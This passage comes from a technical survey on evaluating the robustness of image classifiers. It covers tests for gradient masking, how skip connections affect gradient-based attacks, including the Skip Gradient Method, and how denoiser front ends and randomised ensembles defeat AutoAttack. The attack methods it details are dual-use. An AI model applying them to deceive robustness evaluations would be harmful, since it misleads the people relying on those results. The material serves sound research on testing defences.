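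*MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that reuses adversarial examples from earlier rounds of training, and uses this test as its main argument that the model does not mask gradients. Raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 1,000 lowered accuracy from 52.23% to 52.10%, and raising the number of restarts from 1 to 20 lowered it to 51.82%. The paper concludes that the attack is as strong as it can get and that the model does not obfuscate gradients.

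The figures support a narrower conclusion, that continuing this search with the same loss would find few more adversarial examples. On the model in the main comparison, PGD with 40 steps and five restarts left accuracy at 52.97%. Changing to a loss based on logits left it at 50.89%, and AutoAttack left it at 49.79%. A gap of about three points between PGD and AutoAttack is ordinary for adversarially trained networks (the baselines in the same paper have gaps of two to five), so it is only weak evidence of masking. But the plateau would not have revealed the gap. Masking is also plausible here because the model builds on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and altered images. *Auto-ART* cites a finding that TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings.

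Accuracy can plateau as PGD takes more steps even when a better attack would succeed. Hyperprior's accuracy under PGD was about 79% after both 10 and 400 steps, so the attack appeared to have converged, but a better attack reduced accuracy to under 1%.

With a random defence, the number of gradients averaged per step needs the same check. *DRIFT* uses five in its main adaptive results. On ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 was 57.62% with five draws, 44.39% with ten and 38.57% with twenty. *DRIFT* notes some levelling off at small budgets, but at 4/255 the attack was still improving, so the main accuracy figures are too high by an unknown amount. Accuracy on a ResNet was higher under BPDA (60.19%) than under an attack using the true gradient (53.78%). This is expected, because the filters are already differentiable and approximating their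 gradient only adds error.

### Is the gradient usable?

The simplest check is whether the gradient can be computed and is nonzero. An error in computing it, or a gradient of exactly zero, points to a non-differentiable part or a numerical fault. Noise in the gradient is harder to define. Pintor and colleagues measure it by drawing 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 of the image, and they call the loss unstable if it differs from its original value by 10% or more on average.

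*Keep It Real* uses a more direct test, which replaces the gradient with random noise during the attack. Hyperprior was the defence that failed. After 400 steps of PGD at 4/255, its accuracy was 79.22% with noise and 78.92% with the real gradient. Passing the test is less informative than failing it, because a gradient can be better than noise and still be poor.

The study reports this control only for Hyperprior. For CRDR, it compares the true gradient with gradients from two stand-ins, a trained network and the identity function. At 4/255, the true gradient produced the strongest attack, leaving 35.88% accuracy, against 47.62% for the trained network and 56.36% for the identity function. This rules out a worthless gradient but not a better attack, since the trained network may have been a bad copy, and at 16/255 it sometimes did better than the true gradient. The evidence makes it plausible,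 but doesn't settle, that realistic reconstruction brings genuine robustness.

*DRIFT* compares gradients with finite differences. For each image it picks ten random directions v of length 1 and computes

| v·∇L(x) − (L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / 2η |

with η at 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The first term is the slope according to the gradient, and the second is the slope according to the loss itself. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, and the median length of the gradient was 1.67. The paper takes this as a sign of informative gradients.

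The mismatch is small compared with the length of the gradient, but it is as large as the typical slope along a random direction, so a gradient of zero might have scored about as well. An input to this network normally has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and a random direction in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient. The typical slope along it is therefore only about 1.67 / √150,528, or 0.004. The paper also used the identity function in place of the filters when it computed the gradient, which may explain part of the mismatch.

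Even perfect agreement would have shown little about gradient masking, because a step of 0.01 along a random direction changes a typical pixel by about 0.00003, some 600 times less than the budget of 4/255. Agreement at that scale confirms only that the software computes the derivative correctly and that the loss is smooth very near the image. As the rippled sine loss showed, a correct derivative can still point the wrong way. A more useful test would measure the change in loss along the attack's own direction, over distances up to the full budget.

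### Plotting the loss surface

To draw a loss surface around an input x, researchers choose two directions u and v and plot L(x + au + bv) over a grid of values of a and b. Staircases, plateaus and spikes suggest masking. However, the plot covers only two directions in a space that has 150,528 dimensions for a 224 × 224 RGB image, and the scale of the plot matters as much as the choice of directions.

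*DRIFT* plots the loss on a 41-by-41 grid along two random directions, averaged over 128 draws of the filters, and finds a smooth, nearly flat surface. But the plot covers only about one five-hundredth of the budget in each direction, and almost any differentiable function looks flat at that scale. The grid's coordinates run from −3/255 to 3/255, which is numerically close to the budget, but each direction has length 1 across the whole image, so a typical pixel value has moved by only about 0.00003 at the middle of an edge.

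*Keep It Real* plots surfaces for a bare classifier and for CRDR in its low-realism and high-realism settings. Their standard deviations are 0.0544, 0.3343 and 0.3156, respectively. The paper reports some masking in both CRDR settings but concludes that realism doesn't add to it. The comparison between the two settings is fair but limited, because standard deviation measures how much a surface's height varies, not how rough it is. It is high for a smooth, steep slope and low for fine ripples that make the gradient unreliable. The surfaces also come from attacks that succeeded, and masking should be worst where attacks fail.

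### Models that pass all five checks

Many papers have treated the absence of Athalye and colleagues' five signs as proof that a defence doesn't obfuscate gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that parametric noise injection, which adds random noise of learned strength inside the network, does obfuscate gradients, although its designers had reported none of the five signs.

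Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise. At 4/255, ten-step PGD left the plain network with 50.94% accuracy and a noisy version with 60.60%. When PGD averaged 25 gradients per step, the noisy version's accuracy dropped to 44.50%, so the noise had reduced robustness by about six points, though it had first appeared to add ten. They suggest adding an averaged attack to the list, but say that even this may not cover every case.

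That addition would not help with a deterministic network. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes models in which one part of the loss dominates the gradient and steers the attack in a poor direction. The paper applied the five checks to four such defences, whose robustness had been overstated, and found no clear sign of obfuscation in any of them. On a defence called Sense, FGSM succeeded on 27.29% of images, PGD on 40.14%, SPSA on 37.90%, transferred examples on 9.90%, random noise on none and an unlimited attack on all. These results are in the expected order, but the checks compare attacks with each other, so they can miss the problem when all the attacks are weak.

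Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in 2020 and concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. A differentiable front-end network that misled AutoAttack, discussed in a later section, supports their conclusion. Two later tools therefore examine whether the attack itself was working.

### Indicators of Attack Failure

Pintor and colleagues' tool watches a gradient attack as it runs and reports six faults:

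- Unavailable gradients: the gradient is zero or the computation returns an error. The remedy is BPDA.
- Unstable predictions: the loss varies by 10% or more among nearby points, as described above. The remedy is to average over random draws.
- Silent success: the attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that isn't one. The remedy is to keep the best point.
- Incomplete optimisation: the last ten iterations brought at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. The remedy is more steps or larger ones.
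- Transfer failure: the example fools the stand-in model but not the real one. The remedy is a stand-in that includes every part of the defence.
- Unconstrained attack failure: the attack fails even with an unlimited budget. The remedy is a different loss.

Pintor and colleagues found the silent success bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries of the time.

The tool was tested on seven defences, with 100 images each. All seven original evaluations triggered at least one indicator. Those evaluations had reported accuracies between 32% and 95%, which fell to between 0% and 9% once the attacks were repaired. Some repairs were trivial. For one ensemble of networks, increasing PGD from ten steps to a hundred reduced accuracy from 48% to 0%. No indicator was triggered when PGD was run on two controls, an undefended network and an adversarially trained one.

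Pintor and colleagues picked defences that they already knew other researchers had broken, so these results are less independent than they look. They also compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bug but can't show that none are left. To repair the last two faults, a person still has to work out a suitable loss or stand-in.

### Planting a weakness

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed giving the attack a problem that certainly has a solution. For each test image, the procedure is:

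1. Sample some points well inside the allowed region around the image, and some on its edge.
2. Run them through the defended network, stopping before the final layer.
3. Train a new final layer with two classes that separates the inner points from the edge points without error. If this is impossible, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the test image.

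Every edge point is now an adversarial example within the budget. If an attack can't find any of them, its failure on the original network is not evidence that the network has no adversarial examples. Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to succeed on 95% of images. They also run a random search with about as many queries, because if random points succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative. Moving the new boundary closer to the edge points makes the test harder. They did this for three attacks on one defence. FAB, which had reduced the real defence's accuracy to 0.71%, kept a perfect score, while the scores fell for two weaker attacks, which had reduced accuracy only to 32.32% and 8.16%.

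Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed the test, including two of defences that nobody had yet broken. In one of these two, the attack found the planted examples for only 4% of images because a mistake in the code let the normalisation layers' statistics change during the attack. Fixing the mistake and using 75 PGD steps instead of 20 let the attack find them for 100% of images and reduce the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence used a detector to reject suspicious inputs, but its designers had attacked only the classifier. An attack on both parts reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

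Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved images away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The planted problem can't expose this error because the modified network always starts with the right answer. In the other evaluation, random search solved the planted problem on more than 75% of images, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the problem harder.

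The test also needs changes for networks without an ordinary linear final layer, and replacing that layer could remove a fault in it. To limit this risk, Zimmermann and colleagues rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the originals. An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the later attacks that broke these defences also failed the test, and even stronger attacks on those defences may exist.

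| Test | What a failure suggests | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited budget | The attack gets stuck, perhaps far from the image | Whether it finds adversarial examples close by |
| Accuracy against budget | The attack isn't using the extra room | Whether a better attack would lower the whole curve |
| One step against many | PGD is stuck, or its steps are too short | Both may follow the same poor gradient |
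| White-box against query-only | The gradient leads away from adversarial examples | The query-only attack may be weak, especially on random models |
| White-box against transfer | The same | The substitute may be too unlike the target |
| Random sampling | The gradient attack misses common errors | Almost everything, since adversarial examples are rare among random points |
| More steps, restarts or draws | The attack had not finished | Another loss or method may do better |
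| Zero or unstable gradient | A step function, numerical fault or randomness | A smooth gradient may point the wrong way |
| Random noise in place of the gradient | The gradient carries almost no information | How good the gradient is |
| Finite differences with tiny steps | The derivative is wrong, or the loss is rough at that scale | Whether the gradient is useful across the budget |
| Loss-surface plot | The surface is rough or flat in the plotted directions | All other directions, and larger distances |
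| Indicators of Attack Failure | The attack has a known, usually repairable fault | Faults that nobody has described yet |
| Planted weakness | The attack is too weak to support the claim | Errors in how the evaluation used the attack, and harder adversarial examples |

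## Do skip connections expose gradients to an attacker?

Skip connections add a layer's input to its output. They are the defining feature of residual networks (ResNets), and vision transformers use them too. They became standard because they make very deep networks easier to train, partly by keeping the gradient useful as it passes back through the layers. An attacker computes the input gradient with the same backpropagation, so skip connections might also help the attack.

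### Eight paths through three blocks

Write one residual block as zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(zᵢ₋₁), where fᵢ is the residual module, usually two or three convolutions with their normalisation and activation functions. The derivative of the block's output with respect to its input is 1 + fᵢ′. (Strictly, the 1 is the identity matrix and fᵢ′ a matrix of derivatives.) For three blocks, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂z₀ = ∂L/∂z₃ · (1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′)

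and multiplying out the brackets gives

1 + f₁′ + f₂′ + f₃′ + f₂′f₁′ + f₃′f₁′ + f₃′f₂′ + f₃′f₂′f₁′

Each of the eight terms is a path from the loss back to the input. At every block, the gradient goes either through the module or around it. One path bypasses all three modules, three paths go through one module, three go through two, and one goes through all three. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, whereas a plain network made of the same modules has only the longest one.

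The path that skips every module contributes 1 to the residual product, however small the modules' derivatives are. If each derivative is 0.1, the plain product over three layers is 0.001 and the residual product is 1.1³, or about 1.33. Over fifty layers, the plain product is 10⁻⁵⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, while the residual product is about 117. Skip connections therefore remove one possible cause of gradient masking.

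Skip connections don't guarantee a usable gradient. A module whose derivative is −1 cancels the identity path, and a small front-end network with a skip connection can mask gradients almost completely, as the next section describes. Vanishing gradients are also a smaller problem for plain networks than the example suggests, because careful initialisation and normalisation keep the gradient at a reasonable size. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's signs, so its size affects them less than whether the direction computed at one point is still right a short distance away.

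### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) asked why residual networks train better than plain ones even when initialisation and normalisation keep gradients from vanishing or exploding. They found that in deep plain networks, gradients at different inputs are almost uncorrelated, and they called such gradients shattered. Athalye and colleagues later used the same word for a different problem, in which gradients are missing or incorrect.

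In the simplest demonstration, Balduzzi and colleagues used networks with one input, one output and 200 rectifiers (ReLUs) in each hidden layer. A ReLU outputs max(0, a) for an input a. They computed each network's derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually from point to point. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, with unrelated values even at neighbouring points. A 50-layer residual network fell in between.

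A short calculation shows where the noise comes from. It assumes a fully connected ReLU network with N units per layer and random weights with mean 0 and variance 2/N. It also assumes a "typical" pair of inputs, meaning that each input activates half the units in every layer and a quarter of the units are active for both, as expected if the two inputs activated units independently. A ReLU passes the gradient back only when it is active.

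- For one input, each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by N × ½ × 2/N = 1, so its size stays stable.
- For a pair of inputs, only the units active for both contribute to the covariance, so each layer multiplies it by N × ¼ × 2/N = ½. After L layers the correlation is 1/2ᴸ.
- In a residual network, the identity path adds 1 to each factor. The variance doubles at every block and the covariance grows by 3/2, so the correlation is (3/4)ᴸ.

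The correlation in the residual network still decays exponentially. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and variance, slows this decay. The variance of the signal grows from block to block, so normalisation divides the input of later modules by larger numbers and shrinks their share of the gradient. If the designer also multiplies each module's output by a constant β, the correlation falls only as about 1/(β√L).

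| Network at initialisation | Variance of the gradient | Correlation for a typical pair | Correlation at L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1/2ᴸ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | 2ᴸ | (3/4)ᴸ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 1 | L | about 1/√L | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | 0.01(L − 1) + 1 | about 10/√L for very large L | 0.7 |

At 100 layers, skip connections alone leave almost no correlation, and most of the benefit comes from combining them with normalisation and a small β.

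Typical pairs resemble two randomly chosen images more than two successive points of an attack, which share most of their active units. By the same calculation, the correlation decays more slowly for such nearby points, but still exponentially. If 99% of the units active at one point are still active at the next, each plain layer multiplies the covariance by 0.99, and the correlation after 50 layers is 0.61. For residual blocks without normalisation, the factor is 0.995 and the correlation is 0.78. If only 90% stay active, the correlation is 0.005 for plain layers and 0.08 for residual blocks.

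For PGD, shattering would make successive steps cancel. If the gradients at neighbouring points agree, twenty steps can move a pixel up to twenty step-lengths in one direction, within the budget. If they are uncorrelated, each step's sign is nearly random, and the pixel typically ends up about √20, or 4.5, step-lengths from where it started. Momentum, which carries part of the previous steps into the next one, also relies on neighbouring gradients being similar. On this account, an untrained, very deep plain network should mask its gradients, while an untrained residual network should expose them.

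### What remains after training

Balduzzi and colleagues' analysis applies to networks at initialisation. They checked it on convolutional networks of up to 50 layers with CIFAR-10 images, and gradients again lost their structure with depth much faster in plain networks than in residual ones. But they expected shattering to decrease during training, and called its effect on training an open problem.

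One of their experiments suggests that badly shattered networks seldom become good classifiers. They devised a "looks linear" initialisation, which gives each unit a mirror image with the opposite weights, so that every layer starts out computing

W·ReLU(x) − W·ReLU(−x) = Wx

A linear network has the same gradient at every input, so a network initialised to be linear starts training without shattered gradients. Plain networks initialised this way trained at a depth of nearly 200 layers and performed about as well on CIFAR-10 as residual networks. Plain ReLU networks with the usual initialisation got steadily worse with depth, and at 198 layers they were less accurate than a linear classifier, which reached 40%. A plain network accurate enough to be worth attacking has therefore probably avoided the worst shattering, because it was shallow, it was well initialised, or training reduced the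 shattering. This is an inference, since Balduzzi and colleagues did not measure shattering in trained networks.

Attacks on trained residual networks give some indirect evidence. Wu and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-152 on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255. One FGSM step fooled it on 71.53% of images, and ten PGD steps fooled it on 99.91%. The gradient at the original image was unreliable across the whole budget, but recomputing it at each step was enough for the attack to succeed on nearly every image. FGSM was also less successful at 16/255 than at 4/255, because its single full-budget step can overshoot an adversarial example that a smaller step would have found.

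FGSM also became less successful as network depth increased from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152. Wu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks have steeper loss surfaces. The experiment had no plain networks of the same depths, so it can't show how much worse the gradients would have been without skip connections.

### The Skip Gradient Method

An attacker can also weight these paths differently when computing the gradient. Wu and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, letting the gradient pass back through either the module or the skip connection at each of the last three blocks. For each choice, they ran the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM with small steps, on 5,000 images. They tested the resulting examples on VGG19, which has no skip connections.

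The gradient path through all three modules gave the weakest attack. Leaving out the last two modules raised the success rate on VGG19 from 52.52% to 62.10%. But Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* that success falls when the gradient bypasses every module, because it then carries very little information about the input.

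The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) therefore weakens the modules' gradients without removing them. It multiplies the derivative of every module by a decay factor γ, greater than 0 and at most 1:

g = ∂L/∂zₙ · (1 + γfₙ′) · … · (1 + γf₁′) · ∂z₀/∂x

The attack then takes an ordinary PGD step with g in place of the true gradient. The forward pass doesn't change, and the extra cost is negligible. With three blocks, the weighted paths are

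1 + γ(f₁′ + f₂′ + f₃′) + γ²(f₂′f₁′ + f₃′f₁′ + f₃′f₂′) + γ³f₃′f₂′f₁′

so with γ = 0.5 the longest path keeps one eighth of its weight. Setting γ to 1 gives back the true gradient. For any smaller value, g is deliberately wrong as a derivative of the loss, which makes the method a relative of BPDA.

White-box and transfer results differ sharply. The figures below are success rates for adversarial examples computed on the source network, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps for the PGD attacks. Each layer in a DenseNet-201 block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block, so the network has about thirty times as many skip connections as ResNet-152.

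| Source network | Attack | On the source itself (white-box) | Transfer to VGG19 | Transfer to Inception V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | FGSM | 71.53% | 41.96% | 25.66% |
| ResNet-152 | FGSM with SGM | 76.90% | 47.54% | 29.41% |
| ResNet-152 | PGD | 99.91% | 45.03% | 26.56% |
| ResNet-152 | PGD with SGM | 99.87% | 79.90% | 57.22% |
| DenseNet-201 | FGSM | 81.51% | 49.87% | 31.21% |
| DenseNet-201 | FGSM with SGM | 87.73% | 56.97% | 37.91% |
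| DenseNet-201 | PGD | 99.89% | 57.61% | 36.01% |
| DenseNet-201 | PGD with SGM | 99.67% | 82.66% | 65.48% |

In the white-box setting, SGM raises the success rate of a one-step attack by five or six points but does not improve PGD, which already succeeds on nearly every image. The one-step gain disappears for budgets below 2/255. According to Wu and colleagues, this is because the true gradient gives the best direction very close to the image, but the gradient through the skip connections stays reliable over a greater distance.

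These networks were undefended, so the results don't show whether SGM would help against a network that masks its gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues used the same idea in their attack on random transformations, but they also made several other changes, so it is hard to judge from their headline result how much SGM alone contributed.

The transfer gains are much larger, up to 35 points in the table. Wu and colleagues argue that skip connections preserve low-level image features that different networks share, while gradients through the modules depend more on the particular network. They also report that examples transfer better from networks with more skip connections, but those networks are deeper and differ in other ways too, so the skip connections may not be the cause. The ordering can reverse. Against an Inception V3 trained to resist transferred examples, SGM combined with an attack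 that averages gradients over shifted copies of the image succeeded 52.62% of the time with examples made on ResNet-152 and 46.11% with examples made on DenseNet-201, which has more skip connections.

Wang and colleagues extended the method to other architectures. A vision transformer's block contains an attention module A and a small fully connected network M, each with its own skip connection, so the weighted product is

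(1 + γM′)(1 + γA′) = 1 + γA′ + γM′ + γ²M′A′

Inception V3 has no skip connections, but each of its blocks sends the input through parallel branches of different lengths. In one example block, two branches contain one convolution, one contains two and one contains three, so their gradients get the weights γ, γ, γ² and γ³.

With γ = 0.6, SGM raised the transfer success rate of PGD against VGG16 from 16.34% to 21.04% when the source network was the transformer ViT-B, and from 29.74% to 45.43% when it was Inception V3. The larger gain came from Inception V3, which has no skip connections. This suggests that SGM works by favouring short paths, of which skip connections are the most common source but not the only one. Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically that a suitable γ turns the attack towards directions that lead away from the training data. Their proof covers only a single residual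 block with two inputs and restricts the block's derivatives, so it is weak evidence about real networks.

### Removing the connection from the diagram

Two networks that compute the same function have the same input gradient, even if their layers are arranged differently. For example, a skip connection that adds a convolution's input to its output can be replaced by adding 1 to the central weight that links each channel to itself. RepVGG trains with skip connections, then folds them into plain layers in this way to make the finished network faster. The folded network has no skip connections, but its input gradient is unchanged.

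Koh, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks*, make this point about a different white-box attack. Model inversion reconstructs private training images, such as the faces used to train a recognition system, by following the network's gradient towards an input that the network confidently identifies as one person. RepVGG did not protect against this attack because it left the attacker's gradients unchanged.

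Retraining the network without some of its skip connections made the attack less successful. Koh and colleagues measured the share of reconstructed faces that a separate network recognised as the right person. This share fell from 83.00% to 74.81% for ResNet-101 when they removed the skip connections of the first stage, and from 88.11% to 24.48% for DenseNet-121 when they removed those of the last stage. They attribute the drop to poorer gradient flow during the attack, but retraining also changes what the network has learned. Some of the altered networks also lost accuracy, and Koh and colleagues proposed further techniques to recover it. The result makes it plausible that skip connections help gradient attacks in general, but it doesn't directly apply to adversarial examples, where the attacker only needs a small change to the input that produces a wrong answer.

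Yu and Tomasi (2019), in *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, show that a residual network can compute exactly the same functions as a plain network of the same size if each skip connection spans one layer and there is no batch normalisation. The two differ only in where training starts. Any difference in their robustness must then come from the function that training finds, so a fair test has to train both versions and compare the results.

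### Networks trained with and without skip connections

Few experiments test this under strong attacks. The closest is *Sparsity Meets Robustness* (2020), which adversarially trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and then repeated the training without any skip connections. The last row of the table is for an attack by Carlini and Wagner that uses differences between logits to search for a small perturbation.

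| Test | Accuracy with skip connections | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.07% | 75.45% |
| FGSM | 51.24% | 51.03% |
| Iterated FGSM, 20 steps | 47.25% | 47.22% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 59.30% | 58.44% |

The paper calls the loss of performance significant, but every difference is under one point, and under the 20-step attack the difference is only 0.03 points. If skip connections exposed the gradient to the attacker, the network without them should have kept more accuracy under attack, but it kept slightly less. The comparison is fairly clean because a twenty-layer network can be trained without skip connections. However, it doesn't cover very deep networks, where gradient shattering should matter most.

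It also can't rule out that one version masks its gradients a little more than the other. A gradient-free attack reduced the accuracy of the version with skip connections to 45.88%, below the 47.25% left by the 20-step gradient attack, but the paper gives no gradient-free result for the other version. Neither version was tested with AutoAttack.

Experiments on networks without adversarial training use only FGSM, and their results are mixed. On MNIST, *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that a ResNet withstood white-box attacks no better than an ordinary convolutional network. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (Cazenavette, Murdock and Lucey, 2020) compared plain and residual networks with equal numbers of parameters on CIFAR-10. The residual networks were more robust at every depth when the layers were narrow, but the plain networks were more robust at two of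 the depths tested when the layers were twice as wide.

Differences in how well the networks trained confound that comparison in both directions. The deeper plain networks were hard to train, so they did poorly under attack partly because they were poor classifiers. In the two exceptional cases, the residual networks reached zero training loss so quickly that their weights stopped changing during a phase of training that usually improved robustness the most. FGSM takes a single step, so a higher score could also come from a more uneven loss surface. Yu and Tomasi found that trained ResNets are more stable than plain networks under random noise, but random noise is much weaker than an attack.

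Larger surveys vary the whole design of a network's repeated unit, or cell. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, tested 6,466 cell designs that other researchers had trained in the standard way. A cell has six connections, each of which can be a convolution, average pooling, a skip connection or nothing. Among 408 designs with the same number of parameters, average accuracy over all the attacks and budgets ranged from 21% to 40%. The best designs placed one convolution after another. Adding a skip connection from the cell's input straight to its output didn't seem to reduce robustness if the design also had these stacked convolutions. A single convolution in that position seemed to make the network more sensitive.

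Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, adversarially trained the same 6,466 designs and tested them with PGD and AutoAttack. The ten most robust designs mostly used 3-by-3 convolutions, except on the direct connection from input to output, where a skip connection was the most common choice. This is the best evidence so far that skip connections are compatible with robustness under strong attacks, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The designs rank almost the same by accuracy on clean images as by accuracy under PGD (rank correlation 0.985), so a skip connection in that position may do well under attack simply because it makes the network a better classifier.

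## Can a fully differentiable network mask its gradients?

A fully differentiable network can mask its gradients. Boytsov and colleagues built one that resists gradient attacks almost completely but has close to no real robustness. This is unexpected because most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 contained an obvious obstacle to gradients, such as a rounding step, random choices or a very long loop. A network without one ought to be easier to attack, especially if it has the skip connections and normalisation that help gradients through deep networks. Neural ODEs and deep equilibrium models, which compute their outputs with numerical solvers, can also mask their gradients, but for different reasons.

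### A denoiser in front of a classifier

Boytsov and colleagues placed DnCNN, a small photo-denoising network, in front of an ordinary image classifier. DnCNN is a stack of convolutions with batch normalisation and ReLUs, plus a skip connection that carries the image past the whole stack. They froze the classifier and adversarially trained only the front end, using PGD examples computed against the combined network. They used a learning rate of only about one millionth and made at most one pass through the training images, whereas ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually takes dozens of passes.

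The table gives the accuracy of six such combinations. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ViT is a vision transformer. The budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. PGD ran for 50 steps with five restarts. The fourth column combines AutoAttack's gradient attacks, APGD and FAB.

| Classifier behind the front end | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | Finite-difference PGD | BPDA |
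|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97% | 96% | 85% | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 68% | 65% | 48% | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 84% | 80% | 59% | 3% | 8% | 1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70% | 68% | 28% | 2% | 23% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ViT | 82% | 79% | 48% | 21% | 62% | 0% |

Without the front end, PGD reduced all six classifiers to 1% accuracy or less. The samples were small (500 images for CIFAR and 200 for ImageNet), so the 99% confidence intervals are about ±6 percentage points on CIFAR and ±9 on ImageNet. The gaps between attacks are far larger than these margins.

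The complete AutoAttack package would have exposed the masking in all of these models because it includes Square Attack. Its three gradient attacks alone would not have been enough, although one of them, FAB, had been presented as resistant to gradient masking.

A comparison with a gradient-free attack can mislead if that attack is too weak, as happened with the ImageNet transformer. Finite-difference PGD was too weak for images of that size, at least with ten steps. It left 60% accuracy on the bare transformer, which ordinary PGD reduced to zero. It also left 62% on the ImageNet transformer, more than AutoAttack's gradient attacks did, but this can't be taken as a sign that the gradients aren't masked, as it normally would be.

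### Why skipping the front end works

The front end changes the image very little. If f is the front end and h the classifier, then f(x) ≈ x, so h(f(x)) is nearly the same as h(x). The true input gradient is

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂u · f′(x), where u = f(x)

and the attack drops the factor f′(x). This is BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in. Boytsov and colleagues went one step further and computed the classifier's gradient at x instead of at f(x), since the two points are almost the same. Ten steps of this attack were enough to reduce accuracy to about zero, so the adversarial examples of the bare classifier were still there.

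A function this close to the identity can still ruin the gradient, as the ripple did in the earlier sine-loss example. Take a single pixel and the front end

f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(5000x)

The skip connection supplies x and the convolutions supply the ripple, which changes the pixel by at most a quarter of one brightness level. The derivative is 1 + 5 cos(5000x), which ranges from −4 to 6 and is negative at about 44% of points. If the classifier's loss rises with the pixel value, PGD therefore lowers the pixel when it should raise it almost half the time. An attacker who treats the derivative as 1 always raises it, and raising x by 2/255 increases f(x) by at least 0.0058.

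### Evidence for masking, and the missing cause

Boytsov and colleagues give three reasons to think the effect is masking. First, accuracy falls slowly as the attack budget grows, and doesn't reach zero even at a budget of 1, which is effectively no limit. Second, gradient-free attacks often do better than gradient-based ones, whereas the researchers found the opposite for ordinary adversarially trained networks. (A ResNet-50 trained that way kept 62% accuracy under finite-difference PGD and 53% under ordinary PGD.) Third, and most convincingly, attacks that bypass the front end succeed.

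They also looked for a numerical fault by recording the gradients during PGD attacks with a ResNet-152 as the classifier. No gradient was infinite or undefined, and 99% of the values were below 2,000 in size. Only 10–30% were smaller than 0.01, with or without the front end, so vanishing gradients are an unlikely explanation. The one difference was that the front end produced more extreme values, by a factor of ten to a hundred.

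That difference fits the ripple example, since a small ripple with steep sides would produce large gradients. The success of finite differences on CIFAR-10 also fits, because they measure how the loss changes over a distance. But neither observation shows that the front end learned a rippled function, and a more skewed spread of gradients could have other causes.

The training method may explain why such a function emerges. With a vulnerable classifier that can't change and a tiny learning rate, the front end can hardly learn to remove the perturbation. It may more easily learn to make PGD produce weak examples, much as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues' network did under single-step training. This explanation is a conjecture. Boytsov and colleagues attribute the resistance to gradient masking and document how reliably their method produces it, but their experiments don't identify whether the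 skip connection, batch normalisation, frozen classifier or light training causes it, because all four were present together.

They found only one earlier report of training making a fully differentiable convolutional network more resistant to PGD. That network was trained with differential privacy, which adds noise to protect the training data, and the effect appeared only on MNIST and at low accuracy.

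### How an ensemble defeated AutoAttack

Square Attack was the part of AutoAttack that worked against the front end, but randomness can disable it. Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles of three models and picked one at random for every prediction or gradient. In such an ensemble, the true class's lead may narrow only because a different model was picked, so Square Attack can keep useless changes to the image. Square Attack left a bare ResNet-18 with 1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It left a random ensemble of three bare ResNet-18s with 76%, although plain PGD reduced that ensemble's accuracy to 2%.

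Adding front ends also stops PGD. In the most extreme case, the classifiers behind the front ends had been adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255, and the attack budget was 8/255. The ensemble's accuracy was 94.4% on clean images, 92.4% under APGD on two different losses, and 90.8% under Square Attack. An adaptive transfer attack reduced accuracy to 18.2% by running APGD on the classifier without its front end and passing the resulting images to the full ensemble.

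| Training budget of the classifiers | Single model: AutoAttack | Single model: transfer | Ensemble: AutoAttack | Ensemble: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 41.0% | 15.2% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 56.4% | 32.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% | 43.6% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

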